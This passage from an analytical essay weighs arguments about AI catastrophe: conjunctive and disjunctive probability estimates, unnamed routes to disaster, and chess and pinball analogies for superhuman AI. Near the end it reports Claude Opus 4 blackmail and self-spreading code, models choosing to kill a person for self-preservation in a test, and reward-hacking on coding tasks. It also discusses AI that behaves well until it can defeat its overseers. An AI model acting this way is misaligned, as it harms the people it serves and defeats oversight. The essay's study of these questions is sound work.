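When a story that experts backed fails, their share of the blame should depend on what they did. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the title *AI 2027* themselves, though they later added a note at the top giving median dates from 2028 to 2032. If 2027 passes quietly, they will deserve some blame for making people expect otherwise, but not for a newspaper headline they had publicly corrected.

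Landau-Taylor also cites a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. She warned that the report assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path, chosen because it was simpler to analyse. Anyone who quotes her dates without the warning is responsible for the omission. Palladium complains that such caveats keep careful authors from ever being publicly wrong. The complaint is fair when an author hedges in a report and then tells audiences that the end is near. In the Penny Panic calculation, a listener should use the confidence such an author conveyed in public, not the figure in the footnote.

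Landau-Taylor doesn't show how often experts endorse the exaggerated versions, or whether those who do forecast worse than those who refuse. Without that comparison, the fact that some experts lend their authority to exaggerations is a reason to check what a particular expert approved, but not to distrust experts in general when they warn of disaster.

### Which forecasters do well

Famous futurists have a poor reputation, but their scores depend heavily on who grades their predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's admirers count 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. A harsher grading of a similar list gives 7%. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants to AI safety, takes a more favourable view of futurists' records in general.

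In 2001 Kurzweil reasoned that progress in technology keeps speeding up, and predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. But life expectancy in the United States was rising by only about 0.2 years per year, and the rate wasn't increasing. As the date approached he postponed it, and by 2016 he was predicting much the same thing for 2029. Because he kept the method that had failed, the old miss is strong evidence against the new date.

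People who forecast well tend to know one field in detail and to study their own errors. Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft foresaw much of what computers would be used for. This is a reason to trust warners who know how AI systems work more than those who apply one grand idea to every subject. But nobody has experience with superhuman AI, so even an excellent record of predictions about today's systems may not carry over to it.

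A forecaster's record can also look good because they never predict anything unusual. The economist Bryan Caplan has done very well by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. That takes judgement, but such a record is weak evidence of how likely rare events are, because someone who always bets against them can win for years whether the yearly risk is 2% or zero.

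## Named scenarios and the routes nobody has named

When a named scenario fails, belief in the general claim behind it should drop less than belief in the scenario itself. How much less depends on how the scenario relates to the other ways the harm could happen, including ways nobody has thought of.

### Why details make a story less probable

According to the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Suppose someone describes an AI takeover in which a certain company builds the system, the system copies itself to outside computers, it earns money online, it hires people with the money, and those people release a virus. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The story is therefore unlikely even though each step is likely. The general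 claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as probable as the story, because it would also be true if different events ended just as badly.

Even professionals break this rule. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. Students made the same mistake about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% chance to such a flood anywhere in North America, but 3.1% to one caused by an earthquake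 in California.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story includes a cause, people first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, then don't lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that the cause never occurs.

The forecasters may have a defence, because each saw only one version of the question, and the version with Poland may have given its readers an idea that the others had missed. If so, the error was the low estimate, from people who had failed to imagine how relations might break down. This defence doesn't cover an experiment in which another 93 people ranked possible results for the tennis player Björn Borg in a Wimbledon final, with all the results on one list. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

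In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky discusses the forecasters and warns that futurists can make detailed histories of the future sound far too plausible. His warning applies equally to the story of Sable in his own book. A scenario can show that a route is possible, and Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios are useful for this. But adding details to a scenario shouldn't make anyone more confident of its conclusion.

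Someone who overestimates the probability of a particular story will also overestimate how much its failure counts against the general claim. Suppose someone gives the general claim a 40% chance, and one story deserves only 2 of those 40 percentage points. If the story fails, their belief in the general claim should fall to 38.8%. If the story was so vivid that they gave it 20 points, its failure will take them down to 25%. A critic who treats the failure of a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* as a disaster for the general claim exaggerates the scenario's importance, as does a reader who took it for a firm forecast.

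### What failed scenarios do to the remainder

The remainder is the probability left for routes to catastrophe that nobody has named. Suppose Elena thinks advanced AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. She can name three routes: an engineered virus, an attack on power grids, and a nuclear war that an AI system starts by deceiving governments. She gives each 4%, or 12% in total, which leaves a remainder of 28%. Researchers then convince her that none of the three will happen.

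Tversky and Kahneman found that people break the conjunction rule much less often when they count cases out of 100 than when they estimate percentages (in one comparison, 25% of people broke it when counting and 65% when estimating percentages). So it helps to picture 100 equally likely futures. In 12 of them a catastrophe comes by a named route, in 28 it comes by a route that Elena can't name, and in the other 60 no catastrophe happens.

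The routes might have separate causes, as fire and flood do, in which case the absence of one cause is no evidence about the others. Elena crosses out 12 futures. Of the 88 left, 28 end in catastrophe, so her total falls from 40% to 31.8%. The probability of catastrophe by the remaining routes rises slightly, from 28% to 31.8%, just as the unsearched rooms became more likely to contain Anna's keys once she had ruled out the kitchen.

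All 40 bad futures might instead have the same cause, an AI system with harmful goals and the ability to achieve them. Elena's three routes would then be only guesses about which methods it would use. In the 12 futures where it would have used a virus, the grid or a war, it would use another method instead. Elena has learned which methods the system won't use, but nothing about whether it will exist, so her total stays at 40%. If it could find another method only half the time, six of those 12 futures would turn out fine and the total would be 34%.

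Elena may also simply be bad at judging routes to disaster. Suppose her misses show that she overestimates their probability fivefold. If she used the same judgement to arrive at the remainder, she should divide that by five as well, which reduces it from 28% to about 6%. Since the three named routes are gone, 6% is now her whole estimate.

Researchers can test whether routes are interchangeable by blocking one and seeing what happens. If an AI system in a sealed test can't use its preferred method, it may fail at the task or find another way to do it. But if engineers repair a faulty AI controller in a power station, the fault does not move to a hospital, because an accident has no goal to pursue by other means. Someone who mainly fears accidents or criminals should therefore treat most routes as separate. Supporters of the unknown-route argument treat routes as interchangeable because their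 argument concerns a system that can get its way against human resistance. This is justified only if the argument's second and third premises are true, and a reader who doubts them has no reason to leave the total at 40%.

Three misses are too short a record to show whether Elena exaggerates. She thought there was an 88% chance that none of the three routes would happen. Someone who thought each route was five times less likely would have said 97.6%. A critic who starts with even odds that Elena exaggerates fivefold should therefore be only about 53% sure of it after none of them happens. But if she had also given a 20% chance to each of 50 other dangers, she would have expected about ten to occur. If only two did, that would be good evidence of a fivefold exaggeration.

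It also matters how Elena arrived at the 28%. She may have reasoned that because she thought of three routes in an afternoon, there must be many more. In that case she extrapolated the 28% from the named routes, and any exaggeration in those carries over. But if she got 40% from the premises of the unknown-route argument and then subtracted 12% for the named routes, her poor record with routes doesn't directly affect the total. A critic would have to show that she is also bad at judging premises.

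### What has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, who runs MIRI, reaches a high probability of catastrophe by counting the conditions for survival rather than the routes to catastrophe. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to follow a narrow path to catastrophe, and he replied that survival is the narrow path. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. That figure covers only misalignment, because he thinks the risk of misuse would be much easier to manage if everything else went well.

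Soares's list of conditions has three parts. First, the state of the world must allow a good outcome. There must be a workable plan for using early AGI safely, a leading organisation must accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals. They must notice every lethal flaw in time to fix it, and do much of this work without an AGI to study. Third, the organisation that builds the first AGI must work well internally. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology or leave to build it elsewhere.

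On this view, survival requires all three parts to go right, so one failure is enough for ruin. If each part independently had a 50% chance of going right, the chance of survival would be 12.5%.

But the parts aren't independent, as Soares admits. If humanity handles one of these problems well, it is more likely to handle the others well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, in which case all three parts go right. Otherwise, each part has only a 20% chance of going right, independently of the others. Each part then has a 36% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together would put survival at 4.7%. The correct figure is 21%, because most of the chance of survival comes from the case where humanity is competent. Adding more conditions can't bring the figure below 20%, because a competent humanity would meet those too.

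Soares makes the same point in words, saying that listing more problems can't push the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also grants that some conditions can stand in for others, since a very good technical solution might make coordination between countries less important. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is not competent. His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, in which, by his account, it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He says his argument would collapse if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

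After this concession, the length of Soares's list matters much less than his estimate of competence. The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained that the post states what Soares thinks must go right with little argument, so readers can only compare the list with their own intuitions. Sempere also doubted that the pandemic was the right comparison, because he expected the Department of Defense to handle a threat from AGI and considered it much more competent, for example at blocking exports of chip-making equipment to China.

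The record of past warnings may help critics most here. When people prevent a disaster because they believed a warning, as programmers may have done before the year 2000, that is evidence of their competence. So a critic of Soares should prefer examples of successful repairs to groundless panics, which provide no such evidence. But few past repairs were as difficult as the one Soares thinks AI requires.

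A commenter called titotal noticed that the list leaves out the third premise of the unknown-route argument, that an early AI with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. Titotal added that an AI could do things people don't want without killing everyone. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, answered that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible, because evolution hardly selected people for science or mathematics. He said AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself, though he accepted that this doesn't prove the same would happen in the physical sciences.

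### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Soares had earlier warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each one too low a chance. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, because he would have to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. As van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Yudkowsky thought that Silver should have estimated Trump's chance of passing each stage given that he had passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. If the chances at the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, Trump's overall chance would be 13%.

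Multiplying is valid, because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The mistakes are in the numbers and the choice of stages. People forget to take the earlier stages into account, treat an optional stage as necessary, or are reluctant to use extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 99% can't give a 100-step process more than 37%, even if every step is practically certain.

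The same reluctance can make an event look too probable. A person who never gives any route less than 1% must give at least a 63% chance to a catastrophe with 100 independent routes, even if the right estimate for each route is one in a million. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post by the Effective Altruism Forum user TFD, describes this reverse error. TFD observes that people seldom do the calculation and instead just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which hides the overestimates. But a disjunctive argument makes this mistake only if it overestimates the routes, and a critic has to show which estimates are too high.

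The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known conjunctive estimate of the danger from AI. In a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, he divided the danger into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
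| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than harmful ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the harmful systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

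Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. The six would have to average about 98% for their product to reach Soares's 90%.

Carlsmith gets a low figure and Soares a high one because they disagree about the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith uses "and" while Soares uses "or", but this doesn't explain the gap, because catastrophe happens exactly when survival fails, so either estimate could be rewritten in the other form. A critic who suspects Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy should therefore say which of his six numbers is too low. Similarly, a critic who suspects Soares of the opposite error should say which failure he has given too high a probability.

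Carlsmith's layout also makes it easier to see what a missed prediction affects. If AI progresses more slowly than people predicted, the first claim might fall from 65% to 45%, lowering the product from 5.1% to 3.6%. If biologists showed that no AI system could design a deadly virus, the fifth claim might fall a little, and the others would hardly change.

Sempere had a broader complaint about how people defend high estimates. When someone gives a reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, an advocate offers a counterargument, which may be anywhere from wrong to very good, and then carries on as though the reason had no force left. A defender of Soares's post asked Sempere for an example, and asked if he was accusing Soares of this. The complaint describes a real error of arithmetic even if Soares didn't make it. If a reason would lower an estimate from 90% to 60%, and the reply to it is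 only half convincing, the estimate should end up well below 90%.

### How people judge what a list leaves out

Elena had to decide how much probability to leave for routes she couldn't name. Psychologists have studied how well people do this with a more ordinary problem, a car that won't start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh covered all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch.

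In a study reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), some people saw the full tree and others saw a version with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers calculated how large that category should have been by adding what people with the full tree had assigned to it and to the three missing branches.

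| Who judged | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students with the full tree had given 7.8% to "all other problems", so those who saw the shorter lists did raise that figure, but not nearly enough. They gave most of the missing share to the causes on their lists. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, still made less than half the correction they should have.

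*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* later proposed that this happens because people start by giving everything on the list an equal share and then adjust too little. Five studies supported this explanation, and even leading experts in decision analysis made the mistake. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right share but still fell short of it.

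These experiments suggest that a person who has heard of three routes to catastrophe will probably underestimate the chance of the others. Someone who warns of catastrophe may overestimate a vivid scenario, such as a virus, and underestimate everything unnamed. This is a problem for critics who assume that anyone who overestimates the named scenarios must also overestimate the rest. Correcting both errors would move probability from the named routes to the unnamed ones and might leave the total unchanged.

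However, the question about the car assumed that it had failed to start, so people were dividing up the causes of a known failure. The dispute about AI is mostly about whether there will be a failure at all. Slovic and colleagues report a second study that comes closer to that question, in which people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. But the researchers had removed real causes from that tree, and nobody knows whether the list of routes to an AI catastrophe is missing any real ones, or how many. And if people give every listed item a share, an advocate can raise the total by dividing one danger into ten.

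A record of past failures can sometimes show the total risk without a list of causes. When *Facts vs. Fears* appeared, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when their reservoirs first filled. An engineer who could name causes that accounted for only 1 failure in 1,000 dams would know that most of the risk came from causes she hadn't named. Superhuman AI has no such record, so nobody can calculate the risk from unnamed causes by subtraction unless they already trust an argument for the total.

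### Learning from earlier surprises

The history of science offers indirect evidence about unnamed routes. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence available at the time supported those alternatives about as well. His main examples are Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each settled on a theory of heredity in the nineteenth century without considering ideas that later biologists accepted. Stanford calls such ideas unconceived alternatives, and he infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

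By the same reasoning, any list of ways in which a superhuman AI could cause harm is probably incomplete. But Stanford's argument doesn't show how likely the missing routes are, and it applies equally to theories about how AI systems get their goals, such as MIRI's comparison with evolution. There may be alternatives nobody has conceived in which training reliably produces harmless goals, so someone who uses Stanford to enlarge the remainder should also become less sure of the unknown-route argument's second premise.

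The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin ask how a person could have reason to believe in possibilities they are unaware of, since nobody can consider a particular possibility while being unaware of it. They show in a formal model that remembering past surprises and seeing other people overlook things give a person inductive support for believing that they are overlooking something too.

Their idea suggests a way to estimate the chance of a failure nobody has named. Suppose an engineer has opened 20 factories and, before each opening, listed every serious fault she could think of. Seven factories had a fault from her list, five had one that wasn't on it, and eight had none. She can then put the chance of an unlisted fault at the next factory at roughly one in four. If all 20 had run smoothly, she should have lowered her estimate for unlisted faults as well as for listed ones.

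A missed prediction can therefore raise or lower the remainder. If the predicted harm doesn't come and nothing else goes wrong, that is evidence against unnamed dangers too, provided they could have appeared by then. If a different harm comes instead, the case for a large remainder gets stronger. Baldwin's prediction about bombers failed, for example, but the same war produced the atomic bomb.

The engineer's method works because her factories resemble each other. Someone could apply it to AI by comparing the dangers developers listed for each new model with the harms that later occurred. That would give a fair estimate of unlisted harms from the next similar model, but superhuman AI might differ from those models as much as a new kind of factory would differ from hers.

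### Whether unknown remedies cancel unknown dangers

People who leave room for dangers that nobody has imagined should also leave room for unimagined remedies. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can foresee knowledge that people have yet to create. Anyone who tries to foresee the distant future will therefore be biased towards pessimism, because we can already see some of the problems but not the solutions. A critic might conclude that unknown remedies offset unknown dangers, so the remainder should be close to zero.

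Deutsch is right that we should account for unknown remedies when estimating the remainder, and his point fits Ehrlich's failed famine prediction well. But unknown remedies fully offset unknown dangers only if a remedy arrives in time for every danger. If unexpected remedies prevented half of Elena's 28 unnamed catastrophes, her total would fall from 40% to 26%, which is still high. Equal numbers of dangers and remedies don't cancel out either. If humanity faces five deadly dangers and has an 80% chance of finding a remedy for each in time, it has only a 33% chance of surviving them all.

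Remedies also work better against separate dangers than against a capable agent. A new vaccine would stop one virus, but an AI system that wanted people out of the way could switch to something else. People would need a better way to control such systems or give them the right goals before they built one. AI systems too weak to be dangerous might speed up research on how to do this. Supporters of the unknown-route argument can't ignore that possibility just because nobody can yet describe what those systems would discover.

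Scott Alexander criticizes a cruder version of the objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that since nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that AI is equally unpredictable, and that people should therefore go ahead with it.

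Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but this would be no reason to relax. Listing 100 possibilities, from missionaries to an empty wreck, wouldn't show that the ship has only a 1% chance of killing all humans, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. By the same reasoning, doubling the length of the list would halve the estimate. This is the same trick as dividing one danger into ten, but in the opposite direction.

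Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He says that anyone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But a person can't give 50% each to the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will kill many people but not everyone, and that it will kill hardly anyone, because the three add up to 150%. The 50% figure comes from dividing the probability equally between two options. Still, his rule shows that uncertainty alone can't justify a very low number. Alexander gave a 33% chance of human extinction through AI, and he asked Cowen, who had called it only a "distant possibility", to name a figure and defend it.

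Cowen's better point is that destruction is easier to describe than a good future. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about what might happen, because it is easier to imagine an explosion than to see how a changed society would hold together. If he is right, the number of disasters people can list is poor evidence of danger. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bias that works the other way. People who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan's failure. This bias would make a safety plan for AI seem more likely to succeed, relative to failing, than it really is. Nobody has measured which of the two biases is stronger when people think about AI.

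Even if good and bad surprises were equally likely, a person might have reason to treat them differently. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), Grant and Quiggin interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who can't foresee everything and may face unfavourable surprises. If people wait, they can usually still benefit from a good discovery later, but they can't recover from extinction. Waiting has risks too, since a delayed remedy may come too late to help with another disaster.

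## Predicting the outcome without the route, and how to test it

People can sometimes predict where a process will end much better than how it will get there. Anyone can predict that a cup of hot tea will be at room temperature by evening without following its molecules. People who accept the unknown-route argument likewise expect a catastrophe without being able to describe the events that would lead to it. Critics often take this as a sign that the argument is baseless, but the tea example shows that such a prediction can be well founded. However, physicists have tested the laws by which tea cools, and it is harder to say what could justify similar confidence about superhuman AI.

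### Kasparov's moves and Kasparov's wins

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. To guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only his prediction about the end of the game, which is that the final position will be a win for Kasparov. Vastly many positions fit that prediction, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would prove it wrong.

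An outcome can be much easier to predict than the moves that lead to it. Suppose a spectator has a 30% chance of guessing each of Kasparov's 40 moves in a game. Her chance of guessing them all is 0.3⁴⁰, or roughly one in a billion trillion, but she can still be 95% sure that he will win.

Yudkowsky's other example is a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor has no idea which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that he will catch his flight. Most scientific predictions, by contrast, cover the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be in a century runs a model forward, and the same model gives their positions at every moment in between.

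To make his prediction, the visitor still has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city well enough. If the friend secretly wanted him to stay another week, the visitor's ignorance of the streets would be a problem.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work about advanced AI, describes this state of mind in more detail. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor rejected his story about the first human with amplified intelligence, saying nobody could write it. If you could predict exactly what a smarter person would do, you could do the same and would be just as smart. For the same reason, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, had to give up predicting its moves to make it play better than they could, though they still knew its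 moves would be aimed at winning.

Arbital uses an imaginary second program to show what kind of knowledge this is. Suppose that in every position you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Your probabilities leave out your belief that Deep Blue will have a good reason for whatever move it makes.

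If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, so your chances of winning improve. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the move probably has a strength you missed, and your chances are worse than you thought.

This helps explain why defenders of the unknown-route argument are unimpressed when a specific predicted scenario doesn't happen. To them, it is like guessing that Deep Blue will move its bishop and seeing it move a knight. But this response assumes an opponent as skilled as Deep Blue. A critic may think the opponent is more like RandomBlue, which moves at random, or that there is no opponent.

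Arbital also notes an exception, which is that a more intelligent player has no advantage in a game simple enough for people to know the best play already. For example, no computer can beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. Much of the disagreement about the argument's third premise is over whether protecting humanity from AI could ever be that simple.

### What the chess comparison takes for granted

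Unlike a chess player's goal, a superhuman AI's goal would be unknown. The unknown-route argument implies only that the AI's makers probably wouldn't have intended it. Arbital offers a partial substitute for knowing the goal. Engineers who found a giant alien machine could recognise pipes and power cables without knowing what the machine was for, because those parts are useful for many purposes. MIRI makes the same kind of prediction when it claims that nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire energy and materials.

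That is still weaker than knowing the goal. A passenger who knows only that the driver wants to go somewhere can predict a stop for fuel, but not an arrival at the airport. In chess, the rules make one player's win the other's loss, but an AI system might get most of what it wanted and leave people alive, or even comfortable. The comparison also treats all AI systems as one player and all people as the other, though many systems with different goals may exist at once and some may work for people. So defenders have to show that an AI "win" would be fatal.

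Chess also has fixed rules, which forbid bribing the arbiter or unplugging the program, and it gives both sides equal armies. In the real world, a superhuman AI could use methods that people had never considered, which favours the unknown-route argument. But people could also refuse to build the system, limit what it can reach, or give it a very poor starting position. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage. Even a brilliant chess player can't win with only a king, because a king alone can't give checkmate.

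Finally, people are confident in Kasparov because he has a record. Chess federations turn results into ratings, and from the ratings anyone can calculate what to expect. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of 91%. No such rating exists for a superhuman AI against humanity, because the two have never competed. The nearest evidence is the record of programs against people in closed games such as Go, and the fate of animals after humans arrived, which is a single case.

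The chess comparison is therefore a good answer to Marcus and others who ask how exactly AI would kill everyone, because a person can reasonably expect to lose without being able to say how. But the reason to expect a loss has to come from evidence about the system's goals, its abilities and the resources people have for stopping it, not from the comparison.

### Pinball

Sometimes greater intelligence brings very little extra control. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) imagines an idealised pinball table with no friction and three round disks arranged in a triangle. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. The ball's motion follows simple geometry.

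Picture two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved they leave at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least:

2*L* / *R*

Here *L* is the gap between the disks and *R* is their radius. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a radius of 2 centimetres, the factor is 5 for every bounce. If the balls start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces they are 5¹² times farther apart, or 2.4 centimetres. One ball would hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it. Twelve bounces is the limit for any intelligence, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more precisely the ball is placed.

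Better instruments help surprisingly little before that limit. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces, and making the placement a million times more precise adds only eight or nine more. If taking over the world meant steering elections, markets and wars through a long chain of events as sensitive to small errors as these bounces, a superhuman planner would be only slightly better at it than a human one. AI Impacts also concludes more broadly that the ceiling on skill at tasks of this kind is low. People who are already near the ceiling have less to fear from a more intelligent rival.

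*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that this reasoning would also imply that people can't achieve much, since chaos is common, plans require prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems. Yet people build cities and run airlines.

Heninger's own account of professional pinball suggests how they manage it. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Heninger presents this as an example of chaos limiting what skill can do, but a commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations. That seems right. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, by correcting small errors before they grow.

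The pinball argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a specific scenario in which an AI foresees how millions of people will react over several years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a capable system could reach its goal at all, since such a system would presumably choose routes that let it correct its mistakes. But if an AI had only one attempt to defeat everyone, because people would shut it down after a failure, unpredictability would help the defenders.

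### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics ask what could show that the argument is wrong before it is too late if nobody can name the route. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint most fully. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote it, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. Their commercial interest in continued AI development is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

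Barnett and his co-authors ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that predicts something about existing AI systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superhuman AI as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AI systems strange goals, yet the millions of people who use such systems every day rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would make them act friendly. When such evidence appeared, the two said that their theory had always allowed for it.

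We can make the same kind of request of people who predict other distant events. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years should be able to say where it will appear next month. A climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 will also have one for 2070, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day. Neither has to predict everything along the way, but each can predict what their theory covers. The theory behind the unknown-route argument's second premise is about how training produces goals, and engineers train new systems constantly. So it's fair to ask for predictions about those systems, even if the timing and method of a catastrophe are unpredictable.

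#### Human or alien behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from current systems. In an online appendix to their book they list six kinds of behaviour that they think point to "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had devised.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
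- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and his co-authors answer that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, as it is among people.

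In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, forum user S.K. finds parts of the record much stranger than that. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, and hardly any human employee would have responded to that by pretending to be Hitler. S.K. also asks why human drives should be reassuring, given that people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide.

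This last point seems to rule out "human or alien" as the main test. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* likewise pointed out that a person who became superintelligent might be very dangerous simply because he wanted different things from everyone else. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, though, grants that the worry about alien drives has real force but finds such drives less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

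Most of the six behaviours are also weak evidence for either theory, because we would expect them under both. If users reward flattery, a system trained on their approval will probably flatter, whether or not it has anything like human motives. Suppose each behaviour has an 80% chance of appearing if AI systems have alien drives and a 70% chance if they have human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8/7. Six independent observations with that ratio would multiply the odds of alien drives by only about 2.2, and these six behaviours aren't independent.

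#### Safety by trial and error

The disagreement about repairs matters more. Barnett and his co-authors argue that people made cars, planes and electricity safe by using them, finding faults and fixing them. They say OpenAI used the same process to make its language models much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, without discovering any grand solution.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method will fail at the crucial moment. Engineers can correct an AI while it is too weak to resist, but once it is strong enough to kill everyone, the corrections must already have worked. Barnett and his co-authors doubt there is such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI systems spend a long time at about that level of power, people will have time to see problems and respond.

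Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this with a story about people who enslave young dragons. Once the dragons are fully grown, they will exchange a look and roast their owners, so it hardly matters how quickly they grow. Barnett and his co-authors object that nobody knows what would make a dragon safe, because dragons don't exist. S.K. points instead to *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems one version at a time and still ends up with a system that works against the company. But this is also a story, so it doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

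Much depends on how a system with harmful goals behaves while it is moderately powerful. If it acts on those goals early and clumsily, people will catch it and learn to prevent the next case. If it can recognise when it would lose, it may behave well until it can win. Trial and error would then remove only the careless systems. Good behaviour would be less reassuring than it looks, though conservation of expected evidence rules out treating both good and bad behaviour as signs of danger.

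### The Ponzi scheme and the cookies

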